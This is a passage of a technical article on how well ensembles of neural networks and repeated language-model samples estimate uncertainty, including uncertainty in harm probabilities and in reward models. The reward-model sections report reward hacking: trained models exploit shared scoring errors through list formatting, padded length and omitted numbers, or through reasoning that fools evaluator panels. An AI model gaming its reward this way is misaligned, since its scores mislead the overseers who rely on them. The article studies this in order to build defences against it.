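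The usual way to include a prior in training is to penalise large weights, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred at zero. This can make the spread a worse measure of posterior uncertainty. In the strain example, a penalty of ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) leaves only one best solution, w₁ = w₂ = 2/(2 + λ), and every run ends there. The penalty represents the prior correctly if λ is chosen well, but each run finds the peak of the posterior instead of drawing from it, so the spread vanishes. A real network's posterior has many peaks, so runs can still disagree, but training with the penalty no longer preserves the differences between their starting weights.

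### Giving each network its own prior draw

*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) proposes one remedy, anchored ensembling. Each network has its own anchor, a set of weights drawn from the prior, and the penalty measures the distance from this anchor instead of from zero.

If the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian in the weights, the anchored solutions have the correct mean but usually too little variance. Suppose a single weight has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and is measured as 2 with noise of variance 1. The exact posterior has mean 1 and variance 1/2. With an anchor *c* drawn from the prior, training minimises (2 − w)² + (c − w)², so the solution is w = (2 + c)/2. Over draws of *c*, this has the correct mean but a variance of only 1/4.

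The missing variance comes from the noise in the measurement. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) restore it in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by also adding fresh noise to each network's training data. If the measurement used in training is 2 plus noise *e* with variance 1, the solution is w = (2 + e + c)/2, which has mean 1 and variance 1/2, as required. They prove that this procedure gives exact draws from the posterior for every linear model with bell-curve noise and a bell-curve prior.

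Pearce and colleagues show that drawing the anchors from a wider distribution than the prior would also restore the missing variance. But the right width depends on how tightly the data constrain the weights, which users of most models cannot work out in advance. So they draw the anchors from the prior instead. They prove that the result is still exact for a weight that the data do not constrain at all but that affects new predictions, and for a set of weights that the data tie together perfectly, as in the strain example. Their argument that both conditions hold to some extent in neural networks, which have many more weights than the data can determine, is plausible but not a proof. In their tests on small problems, anchored ensembles made predictions that looked very similar to those of exact methods, and had an advantage over ordinary ensembles.

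Osband and colleagues prefer another version, in which each member is the sum of two networks. One has fixed random weights and serves as a draw from the prior over functions. The other is trained so that the sum fits the data. The sums agree where there are data and differ elsewhere because the fixed networks differ. In their experiments with agents that learn from rewards, this worked much better than anchoring the weights. They suggest that a prior is easier to express through a network's few outputs than through its many weights.

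Another way to make networks differ is to train each on a random resample of the data. But if an agent has never received a reward, every resample contains only zero rewards, and all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere. This is their reason for adding a prior, and it applies directly to rare harms. If no past action has caused harm, networks trained on resampled records may all predict that an untried action is harmless. The fixed random networks can keep the predictions different, but the size of the disagreement then depends on the prior the user chose.

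### Correcting the spread afterwards

Users can also rescale the spread after training. Heiss and colleagues point out that batch size, learning rate, penalties and starting weights all affect how much networks disagree, and that users usually choose them without considering this. Their method adjusts two numbers. One makes every network more or less confident, and the other multiplies each network's distance from the ensemble's average, measured before the outputs become probabilities. The method picks the pair that makes the correct answers in a separate labelled dataset most probable.

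This improved the standard score for predicted probabilities by up to 15% over other calibration methods on text classification tasks with fine-tuned language models. Some corrected ensembles of five models did better than ensembles of 50 corrected by a single number.

In the strain example, multiplying the distances by 10 would correct the ensemble whose starting weights were spread ten times too narrowly. But the user has to find that factor from data, and only a test that separates the effects of pressure and temperature would help. Every model perfectly predicts tests that raise both together, so any factor would score equally well on them. If all the models share one start, the distances are zero and no factor can correct them.

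### Deep ensembles as empirical Bayes

A more theoretical defence uses empirical Bayes, in which the user learns the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. A common rule is to choose the prior that gives the observed data the highest average probability. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* proves that if any prior is allowed, the best priors by this rule put all their probability on the weights that fit the data best. These weights all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior.

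A deep ensemble whose members all reach the best possible fit is a prior of this kind, with equal probability on each member. Its average prediction is therefore an exact Bayesian average.

The proof is correct, but it does not show whether the spread is the right size. In the strain example, every distribution over pairs of weights that add up to 2 is an equally good prior by this rule. All four ensembles in the table qualify, including the one with a shared start. Each ensemble is therefore exact with respect to its own prior, whereas the comparison with τ used a prior the engineer chose before the test.

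The paper acknowledges that there are infinitely many best priors, that the rule does not pick out the one with the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors may be too strong. The two theories about the weld illustrate the problem. A clean scan is more probable if the weld is sound, so the best prior, like stacking, puts all the weight on the theory that it is sound. Every member that fits the data as well as possible then gives a harm probability of 0.02 instead of 0.20.

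The same paper describes an apparently contrary result. Wild and colleagues, who kept the prior fixed, concluded in 2024 that ensembles are not Bayesian unless the networks train jointly with an explicit reward for being different. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different priors. The fixed prior is usually the relevant one for a harm estimate, since the estimate should reflect the engineer's knowledge that half of all old tanks have cracked welds.

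### Whether the networks learn different functions

The networks in a real ensemble might be too similar for their disagreement to matter. Comparing weights alone can't rule this out, because networks have interchangeable units and can make the same predictions with different weights. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) therefore compares predictions as well as weights.

One study trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks from different random starts reached similar accuracy but disagreed about many individual images. Snapshots from a single training run made much more similar predictions, as did networks created by adding random variation around one finished solution, a common way to approximate the posterior with little compute. Some of these networks had weights far from the original solution's but made nearly the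 same predictions.

The difference was large on images unlike the training data. Fort and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers and measured the spread with a quantity closely related to the entropy difference above. The spread was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, and 0.034 to 0.155 for variation around one solution, depending on the method.

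Even the independent runs that Fort and colleagues trained disagreed less often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated, which suggests that the networks shared some mistakes. According to a formula they derive, two networks that are each right on 90% of images and make unrelated mistakes would disagree on about 19% of images.

The order of the training data also contributes to the spread among real networks. In the linear model, it has no effect on where a run ends, so runs with a shared start have no spread. Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights were the main source of variety in real networks, but that data order added to it, especially with larger training steps. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021), networks with the same start but different data orders disagreed on 30.2% of images, nearly as many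 as the 30.7% for networks with different starts. Fort and colleagues got identical networks only when both the start and the order were the same and the hardware repeated calculations exactly.

The members of an ensemble are different functions, and they vary more than the functions from several methods that need less compute, but this variety does not make them draws from the posterior. In the strain example, the models whose starting weights were spread ten times too widely varied the most, and they overestimated the harm probability more than fivefold.

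### A comparison with very long Markov chains

The best-known direct comparison of deep ensembles with a posterior is *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), which ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network that is small by current standards. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a type of Markov chain that treats the current weights as the position of a particle sliding over the posterior, so the chain can travel a long way between draws without landing on improbable weights.

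"What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" ran three Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains on 512 specialised processors and kept 240 draws from each. Every draw took about 70,000 small steps, each using all the training images. The CIFAR-10 run needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. The paper then compared other methods' average predictions with those of the chains, both on normal test images and on images corrupted by noise, blur and other effects.

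In the table, agreement is the share of images for which two methods choose the same class. The probability gap is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of classes, averaged over the images.

| Compared with the chains | Agreement, normal images | Probability gap, normal images | Agreement, corrupted images | Probability gap, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
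| One chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Factorised variational fit | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The deep ensemble was closer to the chains than the variational fit was, although many people regard only the variational fit as Bayesian. The ensemble was still more confident than the chains, and its gap of 0.115 from them would be far too large for an engineer with a harm limit of 0.05. The gap nearly doubled on the corrupted images.

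Matching the posterior more closely did not always improve predictions. The chains were slightly more accurate than the ensemble on normal images (89.6% against 88.5%) but less accurate on corrupted ones (70.9% against 77.0%). So an ensemble's good performance on unfamiliar data is not evidence that it has approximated the posterior well. The model or the prior may be wrong for such data, in which case even perfect inference would give poor predictions.

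The reference chains may not have converged either. Izmailov and colleagues report an R-hat below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very large values for some of the weights. As with the drug model, disagreement about weights may not matter if the predictions agree. But 1.1 is a loose limit, and the chains' predictions still differed noticeably (first row of the table). Izmailov and colleagues also warn that the chains could have missed regions containing most of the posterior.

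More importantly, the table compares average predictions, not the spread around them. In Young's coin-toss example, an ensemble in which every network answers 0.5 would match the posterior's average prediction exactly but have no spread. A close match in this table would therefore reassure an engineer who uses the average harm probability, but it would not be evidence that the networks disagree by the right amount.

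Later work has used the same chains as a benchmark. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) combined deep ensembles with methods such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. In several settings, the combination came closer to the posterior than ordinary ensembles did. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), which still described the 2021 run as the largest of its kind, compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles that also approximate the posterior around each member. Large ordinary ensembles generally predicted as well or better on data like the training data. However, the 2021 results show that methods with better predictions are not always closer to the posterior.

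Accuracy may also explain much of the ensembles' success. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* cites two studies by Abe and colleagues, which found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble gives equally good uncertainty estimates. If so, ensembles help mainly by averaging away mistakes, not through the disagreement among their members.

### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

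Disagreement can be useful without measuring posterior uncertainty, if it predicts how often the networks are wrong. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random numbers and counted how often the two networks chose different classes for new images, which requires no labels for those images. If each network misclassifies a fraction *ε* of the images, the disagreement rate can range from 0, when the networks make identical mistakes, to 2*ε*, when they never fail on the same image. In the experiments, the disagreement rate was close to *ε*.

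They explain this by calibration. An ensemble is calibrated if, among all the inputs for which a share *q* of the networks choose a class, that class is correct for a share q. Take two classes, A and B, and the inputs for which a share q of the networks choose A. Two randomly chosen networks disagree when one picks A and the other B, which has probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If the ensemble is calibrated, A is correct for a share q of these inputs, and on those a random network is wrong with probability 1 − q. B is correct for the remaining 1 − q, and on those the network is wrong with probability q. The network's total error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. If 80% of the networks choose A, for example, both rates are 32%. The two rates are equal for every value of q, so they are also equal over all inputs together.

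This is consistent with the rule that spread gives no upper limit on error, because calibration depends on the correct answers and so supplies information that the spread lacks.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks in each of several ways on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the networks differed in both starting weights and data, the average error was 33.6% and the average disagreement was 34.8%. When they shared the same data and differed only in starting weights, as in a deep ensemble, the error was 33.7% but the disagreement was only 30.7%. Disagreement therefore underestimated the deep ensemble's error by about a tenth, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

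The equality is also an average over many inputs. Disagreement was higher than the error rate for a substantial share of individual images and lower for another substantial share, and these differences roughly cancelled out. An engineer deciding on one action can't rely on such cancellation, because the networks may all be wrong about that action.

### Where calibration fails

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration is such a strong assumption that the result follows almost immediately. The disagreement rate is the error the ensemble would have if its own probabilities were correct, and calibration, in the sense needed here, makes the actual error equal to it.

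Suppose A is correct 70% of the time, but only 20% of the networks choose it. The disagreement is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, but a random network is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. The networks' answers would look the same in a calibrated case with 32% error.

Checking calibration requires correct labels for the new data, and a user who has those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that users may be able to assume calibration when new data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They started with the images on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added images with more disagreement. Calibration worsened as they did so, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and was worse still on a dataset that includes pictures of the same ten classes from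 another source.

So the assumption is weakest where the networks disagree most, which is where a user would most want an estimate of the error. But in the same experiment, error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between error and disagreement levelled off. Disagreement was therefore still a useful warning, though calibration did not explain why. Jiang and colleagues got similarly mixed results with networks trained on one style of picture and tested on another. Disagreement roughly equalled error for many pairs of styles, but not, for example, for networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches.

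Even when the disagreement rate equals the error rate, it measures total uncertainty, which includes chance as well as ignorance about the correct hypothesis. In Young's example, the true probability of an event is either 0.9 or 0.1, and every network gives it a probability of 0.5. If each network predicts yes or no at random with that probability, two networks disagree half the time and each is wrong half the time. The ensemble is calibrated, but because every network gives the same probability, the disagreement comes entirely from the random predictions. It can't be used to tell whether the true probability is 0.9 or 0.1, or even that there are two possibilities.

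## Ensembles whose members share a pretrained model

In the ensembles compared so far, each network was trained from its own random initial weights. Training cost grows in proportion to the number of networks, and Suteu and Şerban (2026) note in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* that it becomes prohibitive for large models. Few organisations that have pretrained a large language model will pay to do so four more times only to measure how much the answers vary.

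Most users therefore build their ensembles around one pretrained model. Some fine-tune several copies of it, which means training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Others keep the pretrained network fixed and train several small networks on its outputs, called frozen features. In a third design, the members share most of their layers, called the trunk, and have separate final layers, called heads. The option that takes the least compute is to draw several answers from a single language model.

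The variance split behind nested R-hat also applies to fine-tuned copies of a model, where pretraining corresponds to the starting point. An ensemble fine-tuned from one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) can estimate the variance due to fine-tuning but not the variance due to pretraining, and its members share any errors from pretraining.

Sharing a backbone or frozen features restricts the spread further. Let φ(x) be the features that the shared network computes from an input *x*, and let hᵢ(φ(x)) be member *i*'s answer. If two inputs have the same features, each member answers both the same way, so the spread is also the same. Suppose a pretrained network reduces each weld scan to its average brightness, which a hairline crack does not change. If the members agree that a sound weld is safe, they will also agree that the same weld with a hairline crack is safe. Suteu and Şerban write that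 members with a shared backbone can disagree about how much to rely on a feature, but not about which features to learn.

### How much variety a single basin allows

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, measured what an ensemble loses when all its members lie in the same basin. They tested for this with linear mode connectivity. Take two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and mix the weights in proportions λ and 1 − λ. The networks are linearly connected if, for every λ between 0 and 1, the accuracy of the mixed network is no worse than about

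λ × (accuracy of θ₁) + (1 − λ) × (accuracy of θ₂)

If the accuracy collapses somewhere in between, a region of poor fits separates the two networks.

When the weights of five networks trained from separate random starts were mixed in random proportions, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from about 73% to 5%. Lion and colleagues then trained one network part of the way, copied it, and finished training each copy with the data in a different order. Mixing the weights of these copies did not reduce accuracy.

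| Five networks on CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 73.4% | 78.2% | 4.7 points |
| Copies of one partly trained network | 73.5% | 75.9% | 2.4 points |
| Copies that also imitate networks from separate starts | 75.3% | 77.6% | 2.2 points |

The gain from averaging roughly reflects how differently the members err, and members from a single basin achieved only about half of it. The later the copies split, the less their predictions differed.

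In the last row, each copy also learned to imitate a network from a different basin. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin can hold an ensemble almost as accurate as one from separate starts, although they needed the other basins to find it. The result is less encouraging for a user who wants to use the copies' disagreement, because imitation made each copy more accurate but did not increase the gain from averaging them. When networks from separate starts received the same imitation training, averaging them gained 3.2 points.

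How much ensemble members disagree depends on when in training they separate. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, networks that shared only their random starting weights disagreed almost as much as networks with different starting weights. Lion and colleagues cite a finding by Frankle and colleagues that runs settle into a basin early in training, sometimes after a few passes through the data. A pretrained checkpoint is usually well past that point. Neyshabur and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint stay linearly connected, though Juneja and colleagues later found exceptions outside image classification.

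### Reward models with different pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) measured both parts of the variance by doing several pretraining runs. They studied reward models, which are networks that learn from human comparisons to score how good an answer is. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers from a language model, or to train the language model itself. Both uses favour answers whose scores are too high. Developers call exploiting these errors reward hacking.

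The team pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models in each group were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they predicted which of two summaries people preferred with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

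The reward models differed much more when they were used to choose the best of 64 summaries. Among the largest, pairs with the same pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, and pairs with different pretraining did so 26% of the time. The model that made the choice gave the summaries it chose an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. A user who compared only models with the same pretraining would therefore have seen less than half of the gap that appeared between models with different pretraining.

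Before combining the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues had to put them on a common scale. Under the usual training objective, the probability that people prefer answer 2 to answer 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(r₁ − r₂))

The preference probability depends only on the difference between the scores r₁ and r₂. One model could score two answers 1 and 3 while another scores them −4 and −2, and both would give a probability of 0.88. The second model would then always supply the minimum of the two models' scores, so the first would have no influence. A small penalty fixed this by keeping the sum of each pair's scores near zero.

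They combined five reward models in four ways. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the best of 64 summaries above one from the original language model. For a single reward model the same size as each of the five, the share was 85.3%.

| How the five scores are combined | Only fine-tuning differs | Pretraining differs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
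| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Using members with different pretraining more than doubled the ensemble's gain over a single model. The choice of rule mattered less. Taking the minimum, which corresponds to acting on the highest harm estimate, worked slightly worse than taking the mean. At the smallest size, however, the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean when pretraining differed.

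The larger reward model used to evaluate these results was trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors. The ensembles also did better when evaluated by a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not been trained on those comparisons, but this evaluation revealed more reward hacking.

### Errors that every reward model shared

Training a language model against the scores exploits their errors more than choosing among 64 answers does. Eisenstein and colleagues controlled this with a penalty for moving away from the original language model. When they cut the penalty to a tenth with the smallest reward models, the summaries scored lower with the larger judge in every case, but more varied ensembles reduced the drop. The average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning,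 and from −0.37 to −0.82 with one whose members differed in pretraining.

In the remaining failures, every member agreed. A language model trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the human comparisons were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes mistakes less likely but the summaries less useful. Eisenstein and colleagues think training pushed the outputs so far from the human comparisons that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

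An agent that searches for actions with a low estimated harm probability applies the same kind of pressure to harm estimates, so it will tend to find harmful actions to which every member assigns a low probability of harm.

Later work has mostly supported this conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against an ensemble of *n* unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n. It adds that models fine-tuned from one base may have correlated errors, which averaging does not remove. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need fewer computing resources because they share a backbone, and cites a comparison in which small trainable additions throughout the network worked better against reward hacking than separate final layers.

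Using different existing models as judges also avoids repeated pretraining, but it did not solve the problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). In that paper, a language model learned from the combined judgements of several evaluator models instead of from correct answers. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first. It later fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising, because the model had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed even when the solution was wrong.

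### A robot simulator with a shared trunk

When an ensemble predicts physical movement, researchers can compare the spread of its predictions directly with their error. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, did this for RWM-U, a published model that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. Its developers train the robot's controller inside the model and lower the reward wherever its five predictors disagree. The predictors share a trunk, and 89% of each one's parameters are common to all five.

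If the spread were the right size and the errors followed a bell curve, the average error would be 0.8 times the standard deviation of the predictions, and 68% of errors would be within one standard deviation. Singh checked this for the released model, for new ensembles with the same shared trunk, and for five independently trained networks. The table shows the results for 100-step (two-second) forecasts.

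| Ensemble | Average error divided by spread | Errors within one standard deviation | The same, when members forecast separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared trunk | 33.4 | 4.6% | 33% |
| Singh's ensembles, shared trunk | 10.5 | 8.2% | 46% |
| Singh's independent networks | 5.2 | 15.3% | 60% |
| Correct spread | 0.8 | 68% | 68% |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, because Singh trained and tested those ensembles in the same way. Independent training halved the ratio of error to spread. About 71% of this improvement came from a larger spread and the rest from smaller errors. The errors of the independent networks were still 5.2 times their spread, and only 15% of the errors were within one standard deviation.

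The program also keeps the spread small by having every member continue from the ensemble's average prediction after each step, so the members' differences cannot build up, while the error can. If each step adds 0.1 to the error and the members differ by 0.1 at each step, the error after 100 steps may be 10 while the spread is still 0.1. Having each member continue from its own predictions instead (last column of the table) helped the shared-trunk ensembles far more than independent training did.

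Disagreement ranked errors much better than it measured their size. On the released model, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would mean that the forecasts have the same order by either measure.

Singh lists several limits. The second and third rows rest on four stretches of data from two recordings, too few for statistical significance. A repeat with 20 stretches and smaller independent ensembles found a similar 1.8-fold improvement. The independent networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and when Singh matched the sizes, the improvement was too small for the test to confirm. All the data came from one robot walking in one way. Singh did not train a controller, so how much the small spread would harm one in practice is unknown.

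### Predictors built on frozen features

In the robot study, disagreement at least rose and fell with the error. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) found a case where the two moved in opposite directions. They trained three predictors on the frozen features of DINOv2, an image network, for a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. A separate small network converted the predicted features into a block position, so they could measure the error in pixels.

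Under the conditions of the training data, disagreement was a useful guide to the predictors' error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56 one step ahead. It fell to 0.22 by step 15 when the predictors had to build on their own earlier predictions, as they do when a robot plans.

Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through 200 trials and compared each with an otherwise identical trial without the change. When the floor became slippery, the error rose to 2.79 times its normal size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal trials went off in only 2% of slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect how the block moved, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its normal level, more than any physical change did.

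The slippery-floor result arose because the predictors barely used the relevant information in the frozen features. That information was often present, since a small classifier could often tell from the features whether the floor had become slippery. Each predictor receives the last three images. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two older images with copies of the newest, which removes all evidence of the block's motion, the prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. In the training data, the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so the latest image and the planned push were nearly enough to predict its next position, and learning to use its motion would have barely improved the predictions.

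Adding members with different starting weights would therefore probably not help, since training would lead them to ignore the motion for the same reason. Comparing the last prediction with what happened did detect the slippery floor. This surprise signal rose to 2.08 times its normal level, but it is available only after the robot has acted.

The three predictors had received only about 5% of the training steps of the published model they imitate, which affects how much they disagree overall. However, Khan and Šiljak found that the published model also ignores the block's motion. They also caution that they tested only one task, in a simulator without randomness, and that the network for reading positions had errors more than half as large as the typical prediction error. Correcting for these reading errors made the effect of the slippery floor larger.

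### What agreement among a language model's samples measures

Repeated answers from one language model all come from a single training run, so they are not separate runs in the sense used here. The model's weights and the question determine a probability for each possible answer, and each sample is a random draw from that distribution. If 40 of 50 samples give the same answer, the user can estimate that the model gives that answer about 80% of the time, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. More samples would only make that estimate more precise.

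Agreement can still predict accuracy if models tend to be consistent when they are right. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* using 265,000 samples, 50 per question, that 53 people had collected for a university course. The questions came from a graduate-level science exam with four options per question and from a mathematics competition. Answers with more agreement were more often correct in every test, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59.

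On the science questions, the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 from 2025, was the most consistent. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini, which was slightly more accurate overall, reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. These error rates come from older models on hard questions, so they are weak evidence about current models. The participants also did not record the exact model versions, although Ding found the same pattern in a small repeat with known versions.

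Wrong answers that a model repeats every time are the hardest to catch. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) credits Tan and colleagues with identifying these self-consistent errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports how well they can be detected by semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples vary in meaning. For ordinary errors, a wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a right one 88% of the time. When all fifteen samples give the same wrong answer, this falls to 46%, slightly worse than chance. Identical samples have almost no entropy, so these errors look at least as certain as correct answers. The paper's own experiments suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes errors more consistent.

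### Shared seeds, prompts and answer letters

Errors on different questions can also be linked. If a group of models lacks some piece of knowledge, their answers to the questions that need it should tend to be right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for this pattern and found that most of it had other causes.

Ali first had single models answer whole sets of questions up to 100 times. A model's knowledge does not change between passes through a set, so only the testing procedure can cause it to get two questions right on the same passes and wrong on the others. Ali found no such correlations in any of the 12 tests where each answer had its own random seed, though the method could easily have missed small groups of correlated questions. Strong correlations appeared in all three tests where the questions in a pass shared a seed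 or a set of worked examples. With a shared seed, every question receives the same random numbers, so a draw that favours the letter B on one question favours it on all the others.

Ali then compared 24 models on 500 multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the errors was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. The pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time and so appeared to know the questions whose correct answer was A.

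Counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right with the correct option in each of the four positions removes most of this effect. A model that guesses the four letters with probabilities *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* passes with probability

a × b × c × d ≤ (1/4)⁴ = 1/256

With this stricter rule, only a weak pattern remained, linked mainly to two pairs of nearly identical models. Ali cautions that several of these analyses were chosen after seeing the data. The results do not rule out shared gaps, because questions that all 24 models get wrong do not affect the test.

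### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies don't share a single checkpoint, but their mistakes still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another, with more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

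On the larger leaderboard, two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they shared a base architecture (by about 8 percentage points) or came from the same company (by about 7). More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after allowing for these factors. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, where good models choose the right option but it is marked wrong.

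Such overlap weakens the evidence from agreement more when the models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong. If their failures are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions and they agree on a wrong answer on 2.4%. They agree on the right answer on 64%, so about 3.6% of their shared answers are wrong. If they always fail on the same questions, they agree on a wrong answer on 12% and on the right one on 80%, so 13% of their shared answers are wrong.

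A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user without the answer key cannot tell which model is right.

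Knowing how often each pair of models is wrong together is not enough to predict how often a whole panel will fail, a result that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) credits to Chen. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of a set of hard questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, as if their errors were independent. These rates are consistent with all three being wrong on a quarter of the questions or on none. The first happens if either exactly one model or all three are wrong on each question, with the four possible cases equally common. The second happens if either exactly two models or none are wrong on each question, again with the four cases equally common.

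## What the highest harm estimate among several runs bounds

Suppose an engineer uses the highest of *M* harm estimates and refuses any action with a harm probability above 0.05. The engineer will then refuse an action if even one run's estimate is above 0.05. The highest estimate is too low only when all *M* estimates are too low, so the rule's reliability depends on how often that happens.

Suppose the runs are independent and each is as likely to come out too high as too low. Then the probability that five runs are all too low is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A dangerous action is approved only if every estimate is also below the engineer's limit. The tank's exact harm probability is 0.20, so a highest estimate of 0.10 is too low but still leads to the right decision.

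### More runs make the rule more cautious

If the estimates come independently from one normal distribution, the highest of M is on average about

Φ⁻¹((M − π/8) / (M − π/4 + 1))

standard deviations above the mean. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, take this approximation from Royston. The exact averages are 1.16 standard deviations for five runs and 2.51 for 100.

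Suppose an action's exact harm probability is 0.03, which is within the engineer's limit of 0.05, and each run's estimate is correct on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Number of runs | Average height of the maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | Average highest estimate | Chance that the engineer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.030 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.042 | 11% |
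| 10 | 1.54 | 0.045 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.055 | 90% |

The action and the limit are the same in every row, so the number of runs implicitly sets how cautious the decision is. Two teams with the same limit but different computing budgets could reach opposite decisions.

The caution the rule adds also depends on the spread, so it is smallest when the runs agree. The four tank runs that reported 0.02 or 0.03 have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the exact answer is 35 standard deviations above their mean. The highest of a billion normally distributed estimates is on average only about six standard deviations above the mean, so even a billion such runs would typically give a highest estimate below 0.06.

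### Wilks' formula and the highest of 59 runs

Nuclear safety analysts can state precisely what the highest result from a set of runs bounds. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes one of their criteria for accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. The metal cladding around the fuel must stay below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95%. Analysts simulate the accident with a computer code. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, usually based on engineering judgement, and draw new values for every run.

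The analysts don't know the distribution of the resulting temperatures, but they can still bound its 95th percentile. One run stays below that percentile with probability 0.95, so *N* independent runs all stay below it with probability 0.95ᴺ. For any percentile *γ*, the probability that the highest run is above it is

β = 1 − γᴺ

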